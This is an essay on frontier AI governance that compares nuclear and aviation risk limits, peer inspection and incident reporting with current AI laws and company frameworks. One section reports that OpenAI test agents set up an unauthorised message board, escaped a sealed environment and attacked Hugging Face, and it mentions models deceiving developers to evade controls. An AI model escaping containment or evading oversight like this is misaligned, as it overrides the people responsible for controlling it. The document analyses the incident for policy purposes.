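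The companies gave reasons for the changes that loosened their standards. Anthropic said that testing every three months had led to rushed work, and that the weapons threat came mainly from users who get around a model's safeguards rather than from insiders who steal the model. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Any of these reasons may be correct, but each company judged for itself whether a change that benefited it was justified, which would be unusual in nuclear power or aviation.

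Developers have begun to ask for common rules. In September, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that the decision should rest partly on "informed democratic choices". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* also reports that the company called for international standards on evidence and safeguards.

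Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve.

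These would be limits on capability, and OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that different labs' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The company says society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the limits or what governments would do.

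### What the laws require

Behrens and Özcan note that in other industries, governments often introduced official risk limits only after a disaster. The United States, for example, passed its first safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Several governments have passed AI laws before a catastrophe, but none of the measures in the table sets a maximum probability of harm.

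| Measure | What it asks of developers | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable" | The provider, subject to challenge |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | State criteria for acceptable risk, and don't proceed if the risk fails them | The developer, subject to challenge |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The developer |
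| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Nothing compulsory, but developers could seek certification | Private certifiers approved by the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The developer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, voluntarily | The developer |

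The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a limit on risk. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. The final text also requires risk to be reduced as far as technically feasible, where the draft required it to be reduced "as far as possible". But the Act doesn't define "acceptable", and its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that they have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

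Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold only determines which developers have extra duties to assess and reduce risk. Under the Act, measures in the code of practice should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the harm, a provision that could have included a numerical limit.

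The code itself, published in July 2025, lets the companies that sign it set their own level of acceptable risk. They must describe how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of likelihood. They also commit not to go ahead when the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria. Companies that set their own limits have good reason to choose weak ones, as critics of Norway's offshore criteria pointed out. The European Commission can object to a developer's criteria, but it has no official figure to compare them with.

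California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition establishes which disasters large developers must plan for but sets no limit on how probable those disasters can be. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

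That gives a company's written promises some legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Both developers now keep their legal commitments in documents separate from their main frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its duties in California and the EU, and said that its main framework included internal practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. The law may therefore hold the companies to less than their better-known policies do.

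New York came closer to setting its own standard. A bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Courts could have interpreted this limit, which was set in words, much as British courts interpreted "reasonably practicable". After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state adopted a version that largely follows California's law and omits the prohibition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

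As introduced in California in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Each organisation would have proposed its own way of keeping risk acceptable. Developers could then have chosen the most lenient certifier, unless the attorney general refused to approve weak standards.

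The White House accord is the weakest of these measures because it is voluntary. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as an agreement on self-policing. The accord involves outside auditors, but an audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers will check whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the resulting risk was acceptable.

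## What carries over to AI

An audit cannot settle whether an AI company's remaining risk is acceptable unless someone has decided what "acceptable" means. A public body can set a limit on the risk, analysts can estimate it, companies can inspect one another, and investigators can work out what caused an accident. These methods have all worked in nuclear power or aviation, but under conditions that frontier AI may lack.

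### Who should choose the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. They rely on a division of labour they find in Starr's work, in which society decides how much harm it will bear for a given benefit and experts estimate how much harm a technology will do. Starr thought that letting experts also make the final decision was a sign of an autocratic society.

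Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of blurring this division by changing the meaning of technical terms. A safety case is normally an argument that a system meets a limit someone has already set. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to set the target. They also object to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when the developer hasn't defined a catastrophe or given a probability.

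Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems are more exact, sorting safety functions into four "safety integrity levels" by how often each may fail when needed. A level 1 function may fail up to 10 percent of the time, and a level 4 no more than 0.01 percent. In the earlier example of a limit on AI-assisted attacks, safeguards could fail in at most 1 of every 500 attempts, or 0.2 percent, which is level 2. If attackers were ten times as likely to succeed, the safeguards would have to reach level 3.

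Khlaaf and Myers West overstate how democratically safety limits were set. They say American safety thresholds came largely from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. But British officials arrived at the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft partly by guesswork, and unelected specialists on the ICRP proposed most of the world's radiation limits. Public authority mattered more after limits were set, when a regulator could refuse permission to a company that didn't meet them. Criticism of the limits that Norway's offshore operators set for themselves supports Khlaaf and Myers West's main point.

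The paper also argues that talk of extinction and of an arms race with China weakens standards. That criticism may apply to some military projects, the paper's main subject, but it doesn't apply to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wants an extremely strict limit because he believes AI could cause human extinction.

### A maximum yearly chance of extinction

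In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Russell said the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The journalist Tanit Koch reports that Russell compares this to the risk from an asteroid. He wants developers to prove, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a set threshold. According to NDTV, he has also asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

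Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes Russell as saying that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" from such a limit. This matches a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction divided by 1 in 100 million. But his limit is a chance per year, and the estimates he cites have no stated period. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over 20 years would be about 0.5 percent a year, or roughly 500,000 times the limit.

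That would still be an alarming excess, but the estimates are opinions rather than calculations. Such opinions can be far wrong. The first large study of nuclear reactor risk put it about 5,000 times higher than American government staff had. Insiders' estimates of AI risk may be just as wrong, whether too high or too low.

The nuclear figures in these accounts also vary. Mint reports that Europe limits the risk of reactor failure to 1 in 10 million a year, while Koch gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as 1 in a million. Both are much stricter than the international benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for core damage at existing plants.

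Existing standards also don't provide a number that a government could copy. The table shows several rules applied to an event that would kill all 8 billion people.

| Rule | Highest yearly chance allowed |
|---|---|
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk to an individual | 1 in 1 million |
| NRC's goal for prompt deaths near a reactor | 1 in 2.9 million |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million |
| Dutch criterion for accidents with many deaths, extended to 8 billion | 1 in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10²²) |

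The British and American rules limit each person's own risk, so they don't account for everyone dying at once. The Dutch rule lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. However, the Dutch government wrote it for accidents at single sites, and the probability it would permit for everyone dying is too small to be meaningful. Choosing among such rules requires judging how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose many people separately. Engineers have no special authority to make that judgment, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's argument.

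A numerical limit on AI risk would do little unless a regulator could turn it into requirements that inspectors can check. The NRC's non-binding safety goals had little direct effect on reactors, while its station blackout rule led owners to buy equipment.

In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell calls for a barrier that AI developers can pass only after demonstrating safety, as aircraft makers and drug companies must. He compares merely slowing AI development to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) proposes a federal agency modelled on those for nuclear power and aviation, with certification before release, mandatory insurance and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model.

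Nobody knows how to demonstrate that the chance of extinction is as low as 1 in 100 million, and no test could last long enough. Demanding proof would amount to banning the most capable systems, but if the regulator accepted a calculation instead, developers could meet the limit without showing that their systems were that safe. The alternatives are to refuse permission or openly adopt a looser limit, as Littlewood and Strigini suggested for safety-critical software.

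### Letting risk estimates inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits, but would not let the limits decide alone. For now, they recommend using them mainly to choose capability thresholds, in roughly these steps:

1. The company or regulator states how much risk is acceptable for a particular kind of harm.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the path from an AI system's abilities to that harm.
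3. They use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit.
4. They identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.
5. The company tests its models for that ability and applies the safeguards when a model reaches it.

Testing a model's ability is hard, but easier than estimating how often the model will cause deaths. A stated limit also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a valuable model is ready, that the risk is acceptable after all. Unlike a rule that names a safeguard, it doesn't lock in a method that may soon be out of date.

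Koessler and colleagues also give reasons for caution. AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, a general-purpose system can do harm in many ways, and a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Whoever sets the limit must also weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty about all of these.

The history of reactors mostly supports this approach. Risk assessments helped owners find weak pump seals and other faults, even though the total risk figures were doubtful. The worry about low estimates is also reasonable, as the comparison of Japanese and American reactors shows.

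If a limit only informs a decision, a company may go ahead with a risk estimate above it when other considerations outweigh the estimate. Aviation is stricter in this respect, because an aircraft maker can't go ahead if its calculation misses the FAA's limit, however useful the aircraft would be. Even meeting the limit may not be enough to win approval. AI regulators could adopt the same rule, so that an estimate above the limit stops a release and one below it only allows the review to continue. Companies would then have even more reason to understate the risk, so outsiders would need to examine the assumptions behind the estimates.

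Risk modelling has made some progress since 2024. Ziosi and colleagues cite two efforts from 2025 that adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation: Wisakanto and colleagues proposed systematic ways to identify and analyse AI risks, and Campos and colleagues proposed a framework for managing them. Late in 2025, a team led by SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The team divided each attack into steps and asked experts how an AI system with given test scores would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. It then combined their answers in a simulation, which produced a range instead of a single figure.

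These models make assumptions visible, so critics can dispute a particular input. But the inputs still come largely from expert judgment, and the SaferAI team used language models as some of its experts. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the use of established risk methods for frontier AI remains limited and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

Suppose a model multiplies five quantities, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result could be off by a factor of about 12 in either direction, so the top of the range is about 140 times the bottom. That range is too wide to show whether a system meets a limit, but the model may still show which of two safeguards removes more risk, because many of the same errors affect both results.

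### Inspection by other companies

David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, argued for peer inspection in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He sits on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams inspect American reactors. Victor says regulation has two functions, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break the rules, and that INPO succeeded by limiting itself to learning.

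Victor wants the largest AI developers working in the United States to set up a body like the nuclear industry's INPO and expand it later. Nuclear companies lent INPO their own experts, but AI companies won't want to lend key staff or expose trade secrets. Victor would instead have the new body hire engineers who care about AI safety and pay them enough to stay.

Simpson and colleagues also think voluntary initiatives can reduce AI risk without burdening companies too much. They address five of their recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators.

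INPO's success depended heavily on conditions that AI companies don't share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes INPO as unusually effective self-regulation, but notes that it also had the backing of federal regulators and the plants' insurer. Victor himself says that government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI, which would remove much of the pressure that made peer inspection work.

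Competition is another problem for peer inspection in AI. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without giving their own company a competitive advantage. AI companies sell similar products to the same people, and an inspector could learn a research idea that gives their own company a lead.

AI companies share a reputation, as reactor owners did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a rare, heavily publicised disaster at one company could damage the whole AI industry. That gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety, but not necessarily enough reason to slow down. An AI company might gain millions of customers if a rival closed, whereas a reactor owner gained little if a rival plant did.

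Outside inspection doesn't have to come from rivals. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reports that its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate". These assessments can confirm a company's claims and supply expertise it lacks, but the company still decides when they are appropriate. Victor similarly criticizes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators in AI companies. He thinks the evaluators would do work like INPO's without the independence that work requires.

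*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models while people use them, rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four arrangements. It finds that self-regulation blocks three of the 20 mechanisms it examines, because those three need a trusted outsider to vouch for what companies report. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes independent certifiers. The paper acknowledges that a consortium could do better if it created an independent auditor.

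An inspector also needs somewhere to take a warning that managers ignore. INPO could go to the owner's board, the insurer and the NRC. A peer inspection body for AI would need at least one of these routes, and an agency that could stop a release would be the most useful.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to War on the Rocks, the agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then found a way out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task.

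No law required OpenAI's later steps, which included extra monitoring, a pause in training and holding back a model. Existing laws come closest to requiring such steps when they hold developers to limits the developers wrote for themselves.

It is unclear whether developers even have to report such an incident. California's SB 53 has required them to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days. Most of the law's categories cover only incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face attack fits that description.

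Aviation's experience suggests that this definition is too narrow. American airlines failed to learn from near misses that didn't look dangerous, and AI companies may likewise ignore an agent that probes its restrictions and fails to get out. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and wants each to be precisely scoped and tailored to specific outcomes. Precise definitions make a duty easier to follow, but a definition based on outcomes will miss many of the warnings that come without harm.

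Reporting also works better when people aren't afraid of punishment. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, says aviation investigators try to establish what happened and prevent a repeat, not to assign blame. He recommends the same approach for AI, along with rigorous testing before companies deploy high-risk systems. The United States has no standing AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which has a legal right to evidence after a crash.

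Voluntary changes at one company also leave the others free to repeat its mistake. The second DC-10 cargo door accident showed the danger of relying on promised repairs. If the Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness that other developers share, a binding order could require them all to fix it, much as an airworthiness directive does.

One case suggests that the American government can act before a disaster when officials are worried enough. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman writes that Russell told him the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic announced a couple of weeks later that the government had lifted the restrictions. But without a published standard, other companies can't tell what would trigger an order, and outsiders can't judge whether lifting this one was justified.

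Russell also told Gilman that an AI chief executive, whom he didn't name, expected governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that the executive considered this the best case. This is believable, given that the FAA required ground-proximity warnings only after the Dulles crash.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons, not power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about the danger. Some also note that researchers have only one nuclear history to learn from, so they can't tell which of its features caused the outcome.

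Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it may show which policies are likely to fail. She finds the research on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic. Its proposals include making developers show that risks stay below set thresholds, giving one outside body clear authority to oversee developers, and deciding in advance which events they must report. These proposals don't depend on AI resembling a bomb, and aviation uses versions of all three.

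War on the Rocks argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful mainly for showing how differently the two are controlled. An American president who can order a nuclear strike has at least been elected and faces some legal restraints, while an AI executive who releases a dangerous model answers mainly to investors. Governments also guard nuclear weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

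*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that nuclear power is a poor guide because reactor technology changes slowly. It recommends learning about fast-moving risks from finance and about attackers from cybersecurity. That is good advice for choosing methods, but finance is a less reassuring model of self-regulation, given how badly banks managed their own risks before 2008.

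### Models replaced within months

An aircraft type may fly for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. But in some ways operating data accumulates faster for the model. To show with 95 percent confidence that a particular harmful response occurs less than once in 100 million conversations, a developer needs about 300 million conversations without that response. A model that handles 10 million a day would reach that total in a month, provided that someone could recognise every harmful response.

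An AI model's service record may be poor evidence of how the next model will behave. Airlines could apply what they learned from one Boeing 737 to thousands of similar aircraft, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. The problem is worse for slow studies, because newer models can appear before they end, as happened during Anthropic's laboratory trial. Rules that name a particular device may also go out of date quickly.

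Mandated safeguards are most likely to stay useful when they don't depend on the details of a particular model. A sealed test environment, a log of what agents do and a working way to shut them down are useful for one model after another, as are incident reports about these safeguards. A safety case stays useful if the developer has to revise it for each new model and an independent reviewer checks whether the old evidence still applies.

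### People who want the safeguards to fail

Most reactor and aircraft risk calculations deal with equipment that fails by chance, but an attacker looks for the conditions in which a safeguard fails and then uses them again. Suppose a safeguard lets through one harmful request in 1,000. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If they succeed, they can publish the method for others to use.

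Deliberate misuse therefore makes numerical limits based on average failure rates less useful. It also complicates incident reporting, because a public report that explains a weakness may help the next attacker. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

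Older industries have some experience with attackers. The NRC requires nuclear plants to defend against a specified kind of attack and tests them with mock assaults. An AI regulator could similarly specify attackers by their skill, money and time, and have independent testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests borrowing FAIR, a cybersecurity framework that assesses the attacker and the defences separately. Mandated safeguards and safety cases can both work as long as the developer says which attackers the safeguards should stop. Confidential reporting can work too, if other developers receive the technical details before the public does.

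### No agreed unit of exposure

AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight-hour or the reactor-year. Conversations are easy to count, but one might produce a poem and another might start an agent that works for days. Risk per model doesn't account for how many people use the model. Risk per year for the whole industry comes closest to what the public cares about, but someone has to divide it among developers.

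Suppose a government wanted to limit the total chance of an AI-assisted disaster to 1 in 10,000 a year. If ten developers each offered five models, each model's equal share would be 1 in 500,000. A developer could double its allowance by selling one model under two names. Air traffic planners and aircraft certifiers settled similar allocation problems with convenient assumptions, but they at least knew roughly how many hours aircraft flew.

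This weakens numerical limits and comparisons between companies the most. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess the safety of an AI system in the abstract. A partial remedy is to set limits for each use. A hospital could count harmful recommendations per patient, and a power company could count dangerous commands per year of operation. Such limits wouldn't cover someone who uses a general-purpose model to design a weapon at home. Mandated safeguards and incident reporting don't need a common unit, and an auditor can check whether a test environment is sealed without knowing how many disasters that prevents.

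### Harms that may allow no second try

Downer's account of aviation depends on crashes that investigators can study and an industry that survives to apply the lessons. If AI caused human extinction, or if people permanently lost control of it, nobody could correct the mistake. Learning from accidents would fail in either case, and so would insurance and liability, although the last two can work for smaller disasters, as they do in nuclear power.

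How much this matters depends on a disputed prediction. Sarah Erfani, a University of Melbourne professor who spoke on the same panel as Russell, considers AI risks serious but doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", according to Mint. Survivors could also learn from many of the disasters that worry experts. Russell's examples of a Chernobyl-scale event include a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid.

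Mechanisms that work beforehand are the most valuable for harms that would be irreversible. A regulator can require approval before training or release, independent tests, and safeguards with a wide margin for error. Investigators can still study precursors, such as an agent that escapes from a test and does limited damage. Nuclear analysts have a fairly good idea of the steps that lead from a precursor to a meltdown, but AI researchers have no comparable account of how people might lose control of AI. They can therefore learn from a precursor that a safeguard failed without learning how close the world came to disaster.

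### International rivalry

A national rule can't hold competitors to the same requirements if the main ones are abroad. According to The Straits Times, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development on the grounds that China could overtake the United States, and China warned against "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". Rivalry weakens strict national limits and licensing most, because they can slow a country down while its rival continues.

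Khlaaf and Myers West answer that the United States developed its methods for limiting nuclear risk during the Cold War, so an arms race is no excuse for abandoning them. The point is fair, but the comparison is imperfect. Delays in building civilian reactors didn't leave the United States without nuclear weapons, whereas companies and armed forces may use the same AI model.

Some people have proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers critics who say that inspectors can't monitor intangible software. A finished model is easy to copy, but training one requires expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. If past trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large reactors produce. Inspectors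 could look for facilities of that size, though they would learn much less about what a finished model can do or where its copies are.

Exchanging safety information may be easier than agreeing on limits. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War created a worldwide version of INPO, and Victor says it now helps review nearly every reactor. But Ding's research on American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, as described by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Governments could begin by sharing reports of how AI agents escaped from test environments, which would reveal less about their best models than a full inspection.
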